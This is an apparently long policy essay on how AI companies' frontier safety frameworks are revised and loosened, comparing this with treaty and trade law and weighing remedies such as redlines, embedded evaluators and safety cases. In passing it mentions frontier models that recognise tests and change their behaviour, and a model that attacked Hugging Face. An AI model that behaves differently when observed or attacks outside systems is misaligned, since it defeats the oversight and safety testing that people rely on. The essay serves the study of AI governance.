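A framework with a complete change log can still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

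That ceiling suggests that companies could promise much more than they do, but it is slightly optimistic. The highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them soon. The researchers also scored only what the documents contain, not how well the companies follow them.

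All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company can loosen such a limit by reinterpreting it without changing the text, and Zhu's method would not detect the change. His measure therefore works best on the most specific frameworks, and a company could improve its future record by writing a vaguer framework now.

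### Before and after at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the assessment, and Stelling and her colleagues compared the successive versions. Later versions of xAI's and Meta's frameworks contain similar changes.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications |
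| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Risks must be "acceptable", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety cases "will be updated" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
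| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | High-risk models: "Do not release" | High-risk models: "Deploy with mitigations" |

xAI (2025) also set a numerical limit on dishonesty in its December framework. It would release a model only if the model was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This was a generous limit, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. But anyone with the test results could have checked it.

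xAI (2026) removed both figures in June. Its new framework relies on unspecified "risk acceptance criteria" with a safety margin, and the final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence. The revision also tightened the rules in some respects. The new criteria apply to development as well as release, and xAI must carry out a full assessment at least once a year. On paper, xAI now has a broader duty to stop, but it has not published the point at which the duty would apply.

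The company became SpaceXAI in July and released its next flagship model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Outsiders could no longer judge the new model against a published threshold.

Google DeepMind's most consequential change was to its threshold for AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" for this, and replaces the 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates".

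The loss of the number, which Zhu stresses, is perhaps the least important part of the change. Under his own coding rules, removing an example introduced by "e.g." is not material. Dropping "can" matters more because a model that could accelerate research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it to do so. The United States wanted a similar rule for missile defences in the 1990s, and Russia objected that an untested ability could still be dangerous. The new baseline could also make the threshold harder to reach, because if "historical rates" come to include years in which AI had already sped up research, progress must be faster still to count as an acceleration.

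Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). According to Zhu, the announcement described the threshold definitions as "sharpened". Both he and Stelling's team report that version 3.0 lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model, as OpenAI's framework does.

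Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it an improvement, mainly because it tracked additional capabilities and required better security against insiders and well-resourced attackers. But the review described the new governance section as "thin". Zhu coded ten changes as strengthening the framework and six as weakening it. The company's change log listed eight of the strengthening changes and none of the weakening ones.

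Meta, by contrast, disclosed the main loosening in its April 2026 revision. It wrote in the change log that the consequence for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier version already called for reducing such a model's risk to a moderate level. Under the new text, Meta can release the model only with strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta also added 57 commitments, more than any other company in the study.

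An earlier Meta change was much harder to notice. By late March 2025, the company had replaced its version 1.1 file with an edited one under the same version number. The original framework covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. The replacement covered only models that exceeded them, although the Seoul commitments define a frontier model as one that does either. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, but only Meta's contained material changes.

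### California's duty to explain

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general enforces the civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes it is unclear what counts as a violation.

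The law does not forbid a developer from loosening its framework. The developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses the levels itself. It could delete a promise to pause, publish its reasons and then comply with the weaker text. The public may learn of the change only after it takes effect, whereas the naval treaty of 1936 required notice and consultation first.

Companies also have some freedom to decide when they owe an explanation, because the law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. xAI, which had stated in December that its framework complied with the California law, removed both numerical limits in its June revision. If that was a material modification, xAI had until about 30 July to publish a justification. Zhu searched for an account of the revision and found none. This does not prove a breach, because xAI could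 argue that the new criteria were equivalent, but it would be hard to call the change a mere rewording.

The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That might cover a change log that presented a loosening as an improvement. But the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and an omission from a change log is harder to challenge than a false claim.

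The duty to comply gives a framework legal force, but it may also discourage companies from writing strict ones, because a developer now risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise but rarely for breaking a vague one. Legal minimums can also discourage strictness. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it went from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it once a year, and California requires only a yearly review.

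Zhu's data do not yet show that the law has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed since, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse.

Some companies now publish a second document for regulators. Examples are OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. With two documents, it could be unclear which one a court would enforce. If only the compliance document is enforceable, a company could loosen its better-known safety framework without triggering the duty to explain the change.

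### The European Union and other states

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, signatories must also send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a change log recording how and why the framework changed.

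This goes further than California's rule because the company has to describe the change as well as justify it, and the regulator receives the update much sooner. The Code also requires frameworks to meet certain risk management criteria, which may limit how far a company can loosen one. But its revision duties do not prohibit loosening, and they require companies to inform the AI Office rather than the public. Zhu argues that a company could satisfy them with a general line in its change log, such as a statement that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive.

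New York has also passed a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits could help show whether companies follow their frameworks. But as Zhu warns, an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework accepts every earlier loosening.

### The proposal to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. He calls this an enumeration duty. A company can justify revising its framework by giving a persuasive reason for the main change, and still leave twenty smaller ones unmentioned.

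He thinks a redline would satisfy the duty, and Anthropic has already published several. He tested one by tracing Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, but the company's written summaries did not identify two of them under the strict standard.

But a redline does not show which edits matter or whether they loosen the rule. In the same revision, none of Anthropic's documents stated whether those two changes loosened or tightened the rules. A company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial edits. A list would solve that problem, but the company would have to decide what belonged on it, and even Zhu's coders often disagreed about whether a company had properly announced a change. Publishing both would be safer, because readers could check the redline for changes missing from the list.

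Producing a redline would take companies little effort, since they already have both texts. Anyone else with both texts can produce one in minutes, so requiring companies to keep old versions available would help almost as much. Section 22757.12 does not require this. Zhu had to retrieve 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not find three other versions. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it against the original texts.

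## Which features kept thresholds in force

In nearly every case, the party that wanted to change a threshold had found compliance burdensome. The cases differ more in who had to agree to the change, what the other parties received in return and how long the rule lasted afterwards.

| Case | What changed | Cost behind it | Who approved it | Given in return | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
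| Naval treaties, 1937–38 | Guns from 14 to 16 inches, battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons | Japan could build larger ships | Nobody for the guns; the US, Britain and France for the tonnage | Notice, talks and a new ceiling | War in Europe after 14 months |
| ABM Treaty, 1985 | The reading of a ban on tests | Future limits on missile defence research | The Reagan administration alone | Nothing | Congress blocked the tests |
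| ABM Treaty, 1997 | The line between theatre and strategic defences | US programmes near the limit | The US and Russia, but not the Senate | Limits on tests, data and notice | Never took effect; the US left in 2002 |
| CFE flanks, 1996 | Map, ceilings and deadline | War in Chechnya, troops returning home | All 30 parties | Inspections and data | New excess in 1999, Russian suspension in 2007 |
| Chemical weapons, 2011 | The consequence of missing the last deadline | Destruction far dearer than planned | The Conference, by 101 votes to 1 | Plans, reports and visits | Russia finished in 2017, the US in 2023 |
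| Missile exports, 2020–25 | The US reading of the rule on drones | Sales lost to China and others | The US alone | Notices and buyers' assurances, at first | Text unchanged, two more US loosenings |
| Bank climate targets, 2025 | Temperature goal, coverage and binding force | Political threats, lost business | The member banks | Nothing binding | Closed within six months |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2018–21 | End date and inspection body | Slow repairs, local opposition | Brands and unions | New enforceable contracts | Renewed in 2023 |
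| Anthropic, 2026 | The promise to pause | Fear of falling behind rivals | Its board | Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Threshold met in November, a delay by choice |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | The pass mark for release, then the practical meaning of "halt" | Delayed releases | Its leadership | Separate review of each safeguard | Some pauses, then release of a Critical model |
| xAI, 2026 | Two numerical limits removed | None stated | xAI | Broader duty to assess models | A flagship release with no published figure to meet |

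Wars, elections and rivals' decisions ended several of these rules, so the last column does not show which designs worked. It is more useful to ask whether a threshold still made a party do something difficult or expensive once the pressure had arrived. The bank targets did not, but the Bangladesh Accord made a brand that had missed its deadlines pay $2.3 million for repairs.

### The price of an escape clause

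A rule with an escape clause may last longer than a rule without exceptions, even though it looks less strict. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have agreed to keep their tariffs low. In each period, domestic firms press for protection, and neither government can predict how hard they will press in future. A government can comply, or it can break the agreement, after which the other never cooperates again. It can also use an escape clause by raising tariffs for one period, paying a penalty and then returning to the agreement.

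The effect depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a party loses 2 by complying in a normal year, 10 by complying in a bad year, and 7 by leaving the agreement.

| Price of using the clause | Normal year | Bad year | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Comply | Leave | The agreement ends in the first bad year |
| 8 | Comply | Leave | The same |
| 5 | Comply | Use the clause | The limit applies in normal years, and the agreement survives |
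| 1 | Use the clause | Use the clause | The agreement survives, but the limit never applies |

Any price between 2 and 7 gives the same result as 5. If one year in ten is bad, the rigid agreement has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9¹⁰) and a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty.

In the model, a government loses less by leaving an agreement when it places less value on future cooperation. If that loss fell from 7 to 4, the government would leave rather than accept a penalty of 5 for using the clause. This is a problem for AI frameworks, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide the race has little reason to protect a reputation for keeping rules that would matter in the 2030s.

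The example also assumes that high compliance costs are temporary. If compliance keeps costing 10, the party will pay 5 every year and never meet the limit again. Japan's refusal to accept naval limits made the 35,000-ton limit harder for the other powers to keep for as long as the rivalry lasted, so they needed a new limit more than a temporary exception. Competition between AI developers seems more like that rivalry than a temporary surge in imports.

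Parties also compare an escape clause with other ways to avoid a commitment. Under the postwar trade rules (GATT), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could instead impose antidumping duties on goods they considered unfairly cheap, which required no compensation, and have done so more than 2,000 times since 1970. They also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". In the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments banned these voluntary limits and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years of an escape. Rosendorff and Milner read this as an attempt to make the escape clause more attractive than the alternatives.

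With other thresholds too, parties had ways around the formal procedure for relaxing them. Amending the ABM Treaty required Soviet consent and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the Reagan administration reinterpreted it. OpenAI must say so publicly if it uses its marginal-risk clause, but not if it decides that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking the competitor clause it contained. Setting careful conditions on an escape clause has little effect if a party can more easily reinterpret or rewrite the rule, and a company that controls its own framework can rewrite it with little consequence beyond some bad publicity.

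Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often lack escape clauses. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, partly because the armed forces help to negotiate the treaties. Their examples come from the Cold War. The naval treaties of the 1930s did have escape clauses, because governments feared surprises from foreign navies. The escape clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks also depended on what rivals did.

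### Expiry dates and planned renegotiation

Parties can also prepare for surprises by giving an agreement an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has a limited duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use limited durations more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when doing so is more burdensome.

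*Loosening the Ties that Bind* models states that are uncertain at first how an agreement will divide the gains. They learn from experience and can then renegotiate. Renegotiation is less worthwhile when outcomes are noisy, because the parties cannot tell what the agreement caused. This problem is acute for AI thresholds, since a developer learns very little from a year without a catastrophe about whether it set the threshold in the right place.

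Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement takes much more effort than using an escape clause and is less likely to succeed. The CFE Treaty supports their view, since its parties signed an adapted version in 1999 that never took effect. The Bangladesh Accord is evidence against it, because brands and unions negotiated successors to a contract that was due to expire. The unions had to agree to the new terms, whereas no outside party has to agree when a company revises its own safety framework.

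### Good compliance with easy rules

A record of compliance may show only that a rule required little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She finds equally few mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

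Downs and colleagues therefore ask about a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

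They were responding to a group of scholars who argued that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement. On this "managerial" view, breaches usually come from unclear texts, limited capacity or changes beyond a government's control, and the remedies are consultation, assistance and openness. Downs and colleagues answer that many of the agreements in question were shallow. The SALT II treaty on strategic arms, for example, let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. They call the Washington Naval Treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever drafted and also the one with the most compliance problems. (They include the battleship Yamato among these problems, although Japan began building it after the treaty had lapsed.)

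The governments that owned chemical weapons eventually finished destroying them without penalties, which seems to support the managerial view. But the two main owners had their own reasons to get rid of the weapons, so the case doesn't show that the same approach would work on an unwilling government.

The banks' compliance with their alliance's rules is even weaker evidence, because researchers found no evidence that the targets had changed whom the banks lent to. Most AI frameworks were also easy to comply with at first, since developers could do so by running tests and writing reports until models came close to the thresholds. Developers' conduct since 2025 is much better evidence, but it covers only a few years.

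Downs and colleagues acknowledge that a possibly misleading compliance record does not prove that enforcement matters. The argument is also limited because nobody can observe what a party would have done without the rule. Loosening a threshold can even be a sign that it was demanding, because parties don't need to relax a limit that doesn't constrain them.

### Consent and legal force

Requiring other parties' consent slowed changes, but how much depended on what those parties stood to lose. The banks needed a two-thirds majority, and 90 percent of the votes favoured the looser rules because every voter bore the same burden. Under the Accord, a brand that wanted more time for repairs needed the agreement of unions whose members worked in the buildings. Russia also had something to lose from the missile defence line of 1997, so the United States had to offer data and limits on tests to get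 its consent.

Consent rules also have to cover new interpretations. Any member of the missile export regime could block a change to the text, so the United States left the text alone and applied it differently. In 1988 the US Senate guarded against this in the INF Treaty by requiring legislative approval for any new interpretation. None of the AI frameworks discussed so far gives outsiders a vote on how it is interpreted.

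Legal force mattered most where somebody had both a reason and a means to enforce the rule. The unions could take brands to arbitration. Congress could refuse to pay for tests that only the broad reading of the ABM Treaty allowed. The naval treaties were just as legally binding, but they had no inspectors or court, and Germany and Italy declared false tonnages.

Companies can also treat a fine as a fee for breaking the rules. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the value of releasing a leading model, so on its own it resembles the escape clause priced at 1. Bad publicity and the risk of further legal action give companies more reason to comply, but the law still applies only to a company's current framework.

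### Outside measurement and lists of changes

Cheating was easy to hide when nobody measured compliance independently, as with the battleships. Inspections at least gave the parties the same facts to argue about. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, could confirm that stocks that had missed their destruction deadline were still waiting to be destroyed, which made the delay more acceptable to other governments.

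Detecting a breach does not ensure that the threshold is enforced. The parties to the CFE treaty knew that Russia had far more armoured vehicles on its flanks than the treaty allowed, but they raised the ceiling to the number Russia reported. Inspection had more effect in Bangladesh, where an adverse report created a duty to make repairs and could eventually lead customers to drop the factory.

Requiring a full list of changes would not always prevent loosening either, since the banks, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed their main loosening and went ahead with it. A list is still worth requiring because a union, regulator or customer cannot object to a loosening it has not noticed, and companies' own accounts omit most material changes by Zhu's stricter measure.

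Some of this checking could begin without a new law. Zhu points out that the EU's AI Office already receives the successive versions and could calculate the silent revision rate for every company that has signed the Code of Practice. He also asks researchers who grade frameworks to state which version they graded, and to grade the framework again after a revision. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower already records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

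### Bounded exceptions and duties after a miss

The 1936 naval clause required notice and talks but did not cap how far a party could depart from the agreed limits. The 45,000-ton ceiling came from bargaining, and the party with the largest plans set it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allowed no extension past April 2012. The two main owners of chemical weapons missed that date as well, but the limit was still useful because all the parties had to decide publicly what would happen next, and the owners could not simply award themselves another extension.

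The chemical weapons rule stayed in force because the duty to destroy the weapons continued after the deadline passed. The Accord's successors also continued the duty to repair. If missing a deadline had ended the obligation, parties could have escaped it by delaying.

A continuing duty to comply after a missed deadline works best when late compliance still achieves the purpose. A shell destroyed in 2023 can no longer kill anyone, though it remained dangerous until then. But security added after a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights does not undo the theft. For AI, a continuing duty therefore needs an interim restriction, such as keeping the model off networks or withholding it from general release until the safeguards are ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had such a rule, and version 3.0 removed it as a general duty.

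### Preparing before the threshold

Keeping existing safeguards is much easier than building new ones. In the earlier example, complying in a bad year costs 10 and leaving costs 7. Suppose 8 of that 10 is the cost of building the safeguards and 2 is the cost of running them. A party that built them in advance now faces a cost of only 2 and complies, while a party that waited faces the full 10 and leaves.

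Anthropic's revisions fit this pattern. It kept its ASL-3 protections, which were in place by 2026, regardless of what rivals do. It dropped the ASL-4 standards, which it had never clearly defined. According to Williams and Freund, the company now specifies safeguards only for the next capability level because it considers plans for more advanced levels "overly rigid". OpenAI had not published a security standard for Critical models when it found that Astra might be one, and it had to write its requirements while managers waited to resume training.

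Companies probably build the cheapest protections first, though, so ASL-3 may have survived partly because it was affordable. Anthropic also narrowed that standard's coverage of insiders shortly before first applying it. An early budget helps only if someone updates it and keeps paying, because the first estimate can be far too low. The US Army expected to destroy its chemical weapons for $1.7 billion, and the estimate later passed $25 billion.

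### Rivals under the same rule

Rivals that were not bound by a threshold weakened it when compliance meant losing ground to them. Japan's absence undermined the naval limits, and China's drone sales gave the United States a reason to relax its export policy. The Bangladesh Accord survived even though Walmart and Gap stayed out. Its members paid for safer factories but could still sell the same clothes at similar prices, so competing with companies outside the Accord did not ruin them.

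Binding a rival to the same threshold does not guarantee that it stays in force either. Russia and the United States were both parties to the ABM and CFE treaties, and both sought looser limits. However, a bound rival has a right to object to changes and usually asks for something in exchange.

How much rivals matter to AI developers depends on the safeguard. Filters that block requests for help with weapons may use some computing power and annoy a few customers. A pause in training sets a company back by months, when the leading companies may be only months apart. eWeek predicts that even the extra computing OpenAI uses for monitoring will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to enter the field. The case for waiting until rivals are bound too is much stronger for pauses than for filters, and companies weaken it when they apply it to both.

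### When the developer marks its own test

Inspectors can count tanks without help from the army that owns them, but an outsider testing whether a model could do the work of a research team needs the model, suitable tools, a great deal of computing power and probably advice from the people who trained it. The developer usually writes and runs the test. If the test shows that the model can do this work, the developer also has to pay for the safeguards and accept the delay.

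A company that must act once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason to choose a demanding test, stop looking early or interpret a doubtful result in its own favour, all of which it can do without lying. Anthropic cited the same incentive to argue for lighter consequences, reasoning that a company will declare a threshold crossed more readily if less follows from it.

Some invented figures illustrate when that argument succeeds. Suppose strict safeguards would remove 90 percent of the danger from models past the threshold, but a developer that would have to apply them declares only one such model in five. If the models are equally dangerous, the strict rule removes 18 percent of the total danger. Lighter safeguards that remove 40 percent, with seven models in ten declared, remove 28 percent, so Anthropic could be right. But if an independent tester identified eight in ten under the strict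 rule, it would remove 72 percent. Changing who decides whether a model has passed the threshold can therefore reduce the danger much more than lightening the safeguards does.

Independent testers might be less effective with frontier AI models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from criminal sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Disclosure would help with sentencing software, which is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. But recent frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and full access to weights and training records does not solve that problem.

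Voluntary commitments also had the weakest institutional design in his comparison, and he acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of that weakness from the effect of more capable models. He alone assigned the ratings. Outside measurement should help a good deal if weak institutions explain most of the difference. But if the models themselves are the main obstacle, even a well-placed inspector could miss a dangerous capability, and a framework would need to treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution.

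### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for an extended period, with access to its staff, internal models and records. An ordinary outside tester may see only a nearly finished model for a short time. METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's research was close to embedded evaluation, and OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit four outside organisations.

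The METR review is encouraging because it shows that outsiders with enough access can reach a different judgement from the company's and publish it, although Anthropic could redact the text. This is true whether or not the review influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met its AI research threshold.

Anthropic has argued that broader external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to use their services. That seems right, since few people will set up a review organisation without knowing that any company will give it access.

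Evaluators with access alone would be weaker than the Accord's chief inspector, who could not work for any of the companies, had to publish on a fixed timetable and made findings that created duties. An equivalent rule for an AI framework would require safeguards whenever the evaluator cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A milder rule would let the company overrule the evaluator but require it to publish both opinions before going ahead. Under either rule, the company should not be able to dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

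The safety committee of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit already has some of the missing authority. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the agreements behind the company's restructuring let the committee require measures to reduce risk. They also require the company to consider only its mission, not profit, when it makes safety and security decisions. The committee depends on information about the company's models, which embedded evaluators could supply, so it would make sense for the evaluators to report to it directly.

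### Safety cases before large training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply safety cases to frontier reinforcement learning runs.

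Safety cases are attractive mainly because they reverse the burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a developer can usually proceed until a test shows danger, whereas a developer that needs a safety case has to stop until it can show that going ahead is acceptable. A weak or inconclusive test then becomes a reason not to go ahead with the run.

A case written before training has to rest on forecasts of what training will produce and on the strength of the containment around it, because the model does not exist yet. In July, OpenAI had already underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. A sound case would therefore include checkpoints at which training stops if the model is more capable than forecast.

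It also matters who judges the case. If the company that wants to train the model judges its own case, the standard can fall without any change to the text. "Acceptably safe" leaves far more room for this than the 45,000-ton limit did. A company can also remove the requirement for a written case, as Anthropic did when it removed its lower AI research threshold.

Thresholds and safety cases could be combined, so that a developer that reaches a threshold must make a safety case for why it is acceptable to continue. Giving an outside reviewer the right to reject that case would supply much of what OpenAI's proposal lacks.

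### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company may promise strict safeguards on condition that its competitors adopt them too. This answers the complaint that a careful developer would only hand the lead to a careless one. When two companies that already have strict safeguards promise to match each other, their promises give neither a reason to relax. But if both start with weak safeguards, each can wait indefinitely for the other to act without breaking its promise.

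The starting point therefore matters as much as the condition, and Anthropic lowered its starting point in version 3.0.

A condition that every rival must meet can also easily fail. If five companies are each 80 percent likely to accept a limit, and decide independently, there is a 33 percent chance that all five accept (0.8⁵) and a 74 percent chance that at least four do. The 14-inch gun limit needed the agreement of all five Washington powers, and one refusal ended it. Anthropic's duty to match safeguards at its AI research threshold has the same all-or-nothing condition. A promise that required only most leading developers to join would be more likely to take effect, but the company would have to accept some risk from those that had not joined.

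Anthropic has also promised, Williams and Freund report, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can adopt them at comparable cost. This promise requires less agreement, because one company can set it in motion by improving its own safeguards. Williams and Freund consider it a useful addition that supports "a race to the top". But the cost condition probably excludes the measures that companies are most reluctant to adopt.

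Promises that depend on rivals' conduct require evidence of that conduct. Britain, France and the United States had to act on rumours about Japanese battleships, and AI developers know little more about one another's internal security. Evaluators who worked at several companies could confirm that each had kept its commitments without revealing how. Rosendorff and Milner describe a similar role for international institutions, which tell the other parties whether a government that used an escape clause has actually accepted the penalty for doing so.

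### Fixed procedure and changing content

Developers have good reason to keep their frameworks easy to revise, because tests improve quickly, new dangers appear, and some early thresholds turn out to measure the wrong thing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes updates to these policies as normal when developers learn more about risks and evaluations. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document for regulators, expecting it to keep changing. Williams and Freund argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too soon. This fits Koremenos's theory, which predicts that parties will want renegotiation when they are uncertain.

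A company can change what its framework contains while keeping the rules for making changes fixed. Rost notes that the US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to AI medical devices that evolve after they go on sale, using "predetermined change control plans". The manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews the plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, but it cannot decide afterwards what counted as an adequate test.

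An AI company could adopt similar rules for its framework. It would list every change and state whether the change tightened or loosened the framework. Before loosening a rule, it would give notice and get approval from somebody who did not profit from the change. The old text would stay in force in the meantime. The looser rule would not apply to models the company was already testing, so nobody could loosen a threshold because a particular product was about to cross it. Tightenings could take effect at once, so the company could respond quickly to a new danger.

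These rules would have blocked or delayed some of the changes described earlier. A notice period, for example, would have kept Anthropic's stricter rule on insiders in place for the first model that needed ASL-3 security. The rules would still have allowed Anthropic to replace a bad test with a better one a few months later.

The reply is incomplete because procedures are also part of a framework's content, and companies can revise them. Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between its assessments, and Microsoft lengthened the time between discussions of its framework. According to Williams and Freund, an outside party already checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but Anthropic can revise those commitments. To stay fixed, a procedure must be backed by something the company doesn't control, such as a statute or a contract with someone who can enforce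 it.

People would also disagree about whether some revisions loosen or tighten a threshold. The same revision can lower a threshold in one respect and raise it in another, as Anthropic's new definition for biological weapons did in May 2026. Treating every mixed change as a loosening, as Zhu's coding does, would be the safer default, but it would delay some improvements.

The most serious problem would arise earlier, when companies decide what to promise. Rosendorff and Milner found that governments sign trade agreements more readily when they know they can escape from them. A developer that could never easily relax a threshold might write a vaguer one, or set it so high that no model would reach it for years. A fixed procedure would therefore need a time-limited emergency exception, burdensome enough that a company would not use it for every difficult release.
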